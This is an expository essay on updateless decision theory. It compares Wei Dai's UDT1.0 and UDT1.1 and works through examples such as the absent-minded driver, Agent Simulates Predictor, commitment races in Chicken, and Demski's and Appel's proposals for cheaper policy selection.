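In ordinary problems the theory gives the same answers as updating. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. Its best prediction at each step is the share of red balls left in the urn, which is also what Bayes' rule would give.

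This original version, UDT1.0, judges its options from the standpoint before any observation but chooses only one output at a time. In the card game, the result therefore depends on what A believes it would do with the other card. If A expects to hide a high card, hiding a low one cuts the average loss from 0.50 to 0.25. If A expects to show a high card, the average loss is 0.50 either way, so A has no reason to hide the low one.

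Dai described a clearer failure in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, a post of 19 February 2010. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Without communicating, each chooses A or B, and both win a prize if their choices differ. The copies run the same code on different inputs, so nothing guarantees that their outputs match or differ. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose either option, A and B look equally good. If it thinks their choices always match, both options look worthless. If the copies break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and lose.

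Dai's solution, UDT1.1, chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Two of the four possible mappings win: copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. Both copies do the same calculation and tie-breaking, so they settle on the same winning mapping. Each then looks up its own number in that mapping to find its choice.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions formally. Let E be a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, and U(E) its utility. A function M, which Dai calls the agent's mathematical intuition, gives the probability of each history. On input X, UDT1.0 picks the output Y that maximizes

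EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

UDT1.1 picks the mapping f that maximizes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and returns f(X). The second calculation doesn't depend on X, so the agent could do it once, before receiving any input. Neither formula says how M should work. A suitable M could rescue UDT1.0 in the game with numbered copies by making copy 1 confident that copy 2 will choose B, but whoever supplied that M would have solved the coordination problem in advance.

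### Does the change matter for a single agent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT in which the agent considers what would happen if its decision function had a different output. In a footnote to their paper, they say they prefer the version that chooses policies, but that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. Commenters in the discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* disputed this. Soares replied that many results once credited to policy selection actually come from refusing to update, and that he knew of no case that required policy selection and did not involve some kind of coordination between agents.

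One commenter offered a case with one agent and a predictor. The agent will learn whether a variable is 0 or 1, each with probability ½, and then choose action 0 or action 1. The predictor estimates the probability of action 1 in each case, r₀ and r₁, and the agent's utility is

r₀ − 100(r₀ − r₁)²

Always taking action 1 yields 1, and always taking action 0 yields 0. Suppose an agent that doesn't randomize expects to take action 0 in both cases. Switching in just one case would yield −99 or −100, so the agent has no reason to change either choice separately. If it compares whole policies instead, it finds that always taking action 1 is better.

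Another commenter argued that coordination, amnesia and prediction all pose the same problem. In the coordination case, two people, one in a red room and one in a blue room, need to press different buttons. In the amnesia case, one person wakes with amnesia in the red room one day and the blue room the next, and needs to press a different button each day. In the prediction case, one person is in one of the rooms and wins a prize if they press a different button from the one a predictor expects them to press in the other room. The same policy wins in all three cases, such as pressing A in the red room and B in the blue room.

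The footnote is therefore wrong if "several agents" means several physical decision-makers. It is more plausible to make the weaker claim that policy selection matters only when a problem can be redescribed as coordination between agents. But that redescription counts a person's predicted or forgotten self as another agent, so little of the original restriction remains.

### The absent-minded driver

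The amnesia case has a well-known relative in game theory, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver going home must pass one exit and take the next. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and passing both pays 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. A policy is therefore a single probability x of continuing at any exit, and its value is

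V(x) = 4x(1 − x) + x² = 4x − 3x²

This is highest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Without randomizing, the driver can get at most 1, by always continuing.

That simpler plan no longer looks best when the driver chooses at an exit. Suppose the driver plans always to continue and, on reaching an exit, thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing is worth only 1. Yet the driver has learned nothing unexpected, since they were certain to reach an exit.

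The randomized plan doesn't have this problem if the driver reasons causally. With x = 2/3, the driver reaches the first exit on every journey and the second on two thirds of them, so a given visit has a 3/5 chance of being at the first exit. If the driver's behaviour at the other exit stays fixed, continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, an average of 1.6. Leaving is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

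An evidential reasoner treats a choice at one exit as a choice at both. If the driver judges each x by its expected payoff per journey, V(x), the best x is again 2/3. But if the driver combines evidential reasoning with the weights used in the causal calculation, the expected value becomes (8x − 6x²)/(1 + x), which is highest when x is about 0.53. That policy earns only about 1.28 per journey. The combined calculation double-counts because it applies the choice at both exits and also gives extra weight to journeys that reach the second.

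*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of equilibrium for players who forget. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its whole policy. In an evidential equilibrium, no player can gain by changing what it does throughout one set of situations it can't tell apart. In a causal equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its action on a single visit to such a set while its behaviour on all other visits stays the same. All three hold the *other* players' strategies fixed, so "causal" and "evidential" here concern only how a player's choice relates to its own choices elsewhere.

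Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, because the Nash test already covers policy changes confined to one set of situations. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, because the effect of a very small change in policy is approximately the sum of its effects on separate visits. If changing the action on a single visit would help, a small enough change across the whole set would help too.

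Neither relation holds in reverse. If we treat Dai's numbered copies as one forgetful player and each copy tosses a coin to choose between A and B, they win half the time. Changing only one copy's choice leaves that chance at one half. This is an evidential equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since another policy wins every time. UDT1.0 can get stuck at such a policy because it changes the output for one input at a time, while UDT1.1 searches over whole policies.

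For the second relation, the driver's payoffs change to 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A driver who always leaves gets 1. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so always leaving is a causal equilibrium. It isn't an evidential one, because a driver who continues at both exits gets 2.

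## Objections to choosing policies, and the replies

UDT1.1 lets Dai's numbered copies coordinate because both copies start from the same beliefs and do the same calculation. Agents from different designers may share neither, which makes it harder for them to coordinate when they meet. Policy selection also takes more computation, because there are far more policies to compare than actions.

### Choosing without knowing the equilibrium

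Many games have several equilibria, and a player needs some idea of which one the others expect. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that an updateless agent has trouble working this out. It does well against opponents who see its policy and then respond, because it has in effect moved first. When two updateless agents play each other, neither moves first. Demski compares them to players who write their decisions on slips of paper without seeing each other's. Players who update may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use earlier games to guess what the others will do.

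The stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, shows how that experience can help. Suppose hunting hare always yields 0.6, while hunting stag yields 1 if the other hunter also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Stag is better when the other hunter is more than 60% likely to choose it. If each hunter thinks the other is 50% likely to choose stag, both choose hare and get 0.6. If past hunts had taught them to put that chance at 90%, both would choose stag and get 1.

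An updateless agent can still take such a record into account, because its policy can be to hunt stag if the record is good and hare otherwise. But it will choose that policy only if its prior treats the record as good evidence, so the result depends on the prior. Demski accepts that instances of one agent can share a prior. Separate agents have similar beliefs mainly because they have learned about the same world, so if they set aside what they have learned, they have no reason to expect their priors to match.

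Learning doesn't guarantee a good result either. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium involve repeated play, real or imagined. According to the folk theorem of game theory, repetition makes a very wide range of outcomes equilibria, including some bad ones. Demski says repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, where cooperation is possible but the players still have to trust each other to aim for it.

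Even agents that cooperate by logical proof seem to depend on something like learning. The program FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other player will cooperate. Demski points out that the standard way to compute its behaviour resembles a repeated game in which FairBot cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

One commenter replied that no player can be best against every possible opponent. Demski agreed, but his complaint was that Nash equilibrium doesn't give players a way to identify the best policy given their uncertainty, as a single agent facing an uncertain world can at least do. It assumes that the players already know which equilibrium they are in.

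### Agent Simulates Predictor

A variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor shows how an agent can lose by working out too much about another player. The predictor has less computing power than the agent but can still reason about the agent in general terms.

1. The predictor does its limited calculation, then fills the second box or leaves it empty.
2. The agent repeats that calculation and learns what the predictor did.
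3. With the prediction settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor foresaw this argument without simulating the agent in detail, so it left the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000.

An evidential reasoner with too little computing power to do the second step would still treat the prediction as correlated with its choice, so it would take one box and get $1 million. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

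Choosing a policy before any observation doesn't prevent this, because the agent learns the prediction by thinking rather than by observing. UDT1.1 doesn't count the results of the agent's own calculations among the observations it plans for. To get the million, the agent would have to decide to take one box before completing the simulation, when its beliefs might still be poor.

One objection is that the agent chose correctly, and that intelligent agents do worse only because of how the problem is set up. But if the game is part of a long series, a predictor that learns from experience will come to expect whatever the agent usually does. An agent that regularly takes one box will then find the second box full, whatever its source code. The payoff depends on the agent's behaviour, so this seems a fair test of its policy.

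Demski sees a close connection between this problem and equilibrium selection. In both, an agent that thinks longer learns more about the other players but can lose influence over them. Demski still favours ignoring updates about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed, but doubts that an agent can treat the results of its own reasoning the same way. One suggestion is that agents should learn when to behave as if they had not updated, instead of relying on a fixed prior.

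### Commitment in Chicken

In the earlier version of Chicken, a driver who knows that the other has committed to going straight gets 0.3 by swerving and 0 by crashing. Swerving is the best response, but it gives the committed driver 1, so a driver who is willing to swerve gives other drivers a reason to commit.

Suppose a driver must decide whether to commit before learning anything about the other. Let p be the probability that the other driver will wait and respond, and suppose that two drivers who both wait will both swerve and get 0.7. Committing is worth p, and waiting is worth

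0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

so committing is better whenever p is above one half. If both drivers put p at 0.6, each expects 0.6 from committing and 0.54 from waiting. Both commit, and they crash.

Martín Soto argued in February 2024 that updatelessness does not remove this problem. An updateless driver commits whenever its prior favours doing so, and two such drivers can have priors that lead to a crash. Waiting for more information avoids the crash but lets the other driver determine the outcome. Merely thinking about the other driver's incentives can also let the other driver determine it, so the two are in a commitment race, in which each has a reason to commit before thinking much.

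A defender of updatelessness can answer that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says the earlier self must still decide which later actions should depend on which information. No rule settles that for every prior. The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

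Another reply is that an agent should sometimes decline to give the best response. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes a driver in the game of Chicken who would go straight against anyone from one who commits to going straight because it expects its opponent to swerve. Crashing into the first driver achieves nothing, but a policy of crashing into the second could deter that driver from committing.

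The commenter then proposed a program that picks the action with the highest utility it can prove it will get. Another commenter asked what would happen if this program could simulate a human opponent. The human could go straight, knowing that the program would prove this and swerve. The first commenter agreed. Like the agent that simulates its predictor, the program fails because it treats the other player's move as settled once it has worked out what that move is.

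A milder policy is to go straight only some of the time. If the drivers agree to toss a coin for who goes straight, each expects a payoff of 0.65. If one driver refuses and commits to going straight, the other can go straight with probability s, which leaves the committed driver with an expected payoff of 1 − s. Any s above 0.35 makes the commitment worse for that driver than the coin toss. At s = 0.4, the committed driver expects 0.6, while the driver enforcing the policy expects 0.18 instead of the 0.3 it would get by swerving.

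This deters only drivers who can foresee the policy and accept the coin toss as an alternative. If the drivers have different ideas of a fair division and each punishes the other for rejecting theirs, they may still crash. The reply gives a good reason not to swerve every time, but the drivers still have to agree on what to enforce.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni recommends asking what bargainers would plausibly believe about each other, instead of assuming that they will reach a Nash equilibrium. In his main example, Alice and Bob bargain through programs that can make binding, conditional commitments. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, to avoid making an incompatible demand. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob reads it, since reading it suggests that he will adjust to her demands. Bob may then prefer to commit without reading her program,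 even at some risk of conflict.

Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demands when they conflict with Alice's, but Alice would have a reason to demand more from that program too. Following the same decision theory would not help them enough either. They could still model the bargain differently or have different evidence, so one's choice might be little help in predicting the other's.

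An obvious objection is that capable agents will learn to predict each other. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may be a poor guide to an unusually important bargain, especially if the other side has since changed its views. Appel's convergence result doesn't address this worry, because his players face the same game repeatedly. The important question in the Chicken calculation is then why a driver would put p above or below one half. DiGiovanni concludes only that assuming an equilibrium can hide the beliefs that would cause or prevent conflict, not that conflict is inevitable.

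### The number of policies

An agent with m possible actions and k possible observations has mᵏ deterministic policies. With 3 actions and 20 observations, it would have about 3.5 billion policies to compare, while an agent that waits for its observation has to compare only 3 actions.

The number of policies grows much faster when the agent acts repeatedly and remembers what it has seen. Suppose that on each of ten turns it makes a yes-or-no observation and then chooses between two actions. There are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible observation histories, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits.

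The agent can avoid this search when its choices in different situations don't affect one another, but policy selection is supposed to help in exactly the cases where they do.

### Letting early beliefs decide how to use later ones

In late 2017, Demski proposed a method that needs less computation in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. For problem number n, the agent first runs a logical inductor for a small number of steps, f(n), and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and applies the policy to the later beliefs to get an action.

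Each policy here is a program, not a table with an entry for every observation. One simple program chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the later beliefs. Another cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma slightly more often than it expects the other player to cooperate. The agent considers a limited set of programs at first and adds more as n grows, slowly enough that the early beliefs can evaluate them.

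This method solves Agent Simulates Predictor if f(n) is small enough. At the early stage, the agent doesn't know the prediction, but the predictor can work out which policy the agent will choose. A policy of taking one box therefore looks best, and the predictor fills the second box. The agent can calculate the prediction later, but this does no harm because the agent has already chosen its policy. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time, which gains it nearly $50 on average.

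An agent using the same approach pays in counterfactual mugging when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, as long as the early inductor can't calculate it. But Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f. If f(n) is too small, the early beliefs may be nonsense, and if it is too large, the agent may already know the fact it needed to ignore. A commenter suggested using still earlier beliefs to decide how the early beliefs should choose, but that leaves the same problem of deciding which earlier beliefs to use.

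Demski also expects the method to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll destroys a bridge only if the agent crosses it as an exploratory move. A deliberate crossing would be safe, yet Demski sketches a proof that the agent would eventually persuade itself never to cross deliberately. One commenter doubted the proof.

The agent is also stuck with its early policy unless that policy includes a way to reconsider. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study a related question, when agents preserve their properties over time, and sketch positive results for expected-utility maximizers using several versions of UDT. Earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard ran into serious logical obstacles.

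### UDT1.01 and unplanned observations

In 2024, Appel took a different approach with an algorithm called UDT1.01, which chooses actions locally while taking account of their effects elsewhere. It builds on the idea of an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. Suppose an agent will see either red or blue. Let x be its probability of taking action 1 after red, and y its probability of taking action 1 after blue. If the value of its policy is

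V = 0.2 + 0.5x − 0.3y

then V is affine. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 whatever y is, and raising y from 0 to 1 subtracts 0.3 whatever x is. The agent can choose x = 1 and y = 0 separately and still find the best policy, worth 0.7.

Dai's game with numbered copies doesn't work this way. If x and y are the probabilities that copies 1 and 2 choose A, their chance of choosing differently is

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) = x + y − 2xy

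Raising x helps when y is below one half and hurts when y is above it, so this function isn't affine.

Appel's condition, local affineness, requires that after any given history, the probability of each next observation be an affine function of the agent's policy. An action in one situation then has a fixed effect on the probability of an observation in another, whatever the agent does elsewhere. If the policy's *value* is also affine, an agent with 3 actions and 20 observations needs to evaluate only 60 action-observation pairs instead of 3.5 billion policies.

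Affine probabilities don't guarantee an affine value, however. In Appel's example, an agent can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and the monster is prepared, and wins, with the same probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. Each probability changes linearly with p, but multiplying two of them produces the p² term.

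Appel proposes estimating the current policy and checking whether taking each action slightly more often would help. Fighting slightly more often helps when p is below 1/4 and hurts when p is above it. An agent that fights when its estimate of p is below that point and plays safe when it is above can't consistently expect to do either. If it predicts itself well, its estimate should settle near 1/4. This method finds a good policy without searching all of them, but it may stop at one that is only better than its close neighbours. Appel expects it to work well enough when there are many possible directions for improvement.

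The agent also has to deal with unplanned observations, which are information its policy did not cover in advance. An agent can plan for seeing red or blue, but to choose that plan it must calculate how well different actions would work, and the results also affect its choice. It could plan for those results too, but working out the larger plan would require more calculations and produce more unplanned observations.

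An agent using UDT1.01 therefore plans over ordinary observations while still using what it learns by thinking. To judge an action's effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs. To judge the action's effects on a branch that did not happen, it uses the beliefs it held just before learning which branch it was in. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would judge the benefit of paying from its beliefs just before the coin toss, even after seeing tails.

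Choosing policies does not bind the agent permanently to its earliest beliefs. As a rough test, Appel suggests comparing the probability of reaching the present situation with how much the choice made there changes the probabilities at the start. If the situation has a 20% probability and the choice changes an early probability by only 3 percentage points, the choice's direct consequences will usually matter more. An agent could therefore abandon a foolish early commitment if its later choices seldom have much influence on the past.

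Appel shows that, under strong assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 to the agent's behaviour in any planned-for situation does at least as well as adding the same amount of any other algorithm. Appel could not combine UDT1.01 directly with a logical inductor, and this kind of shortcut cannot work in some environments. If an environment rewards one exact policy and punishes every departure from it, the agent cannot use small improvements to find that policy.
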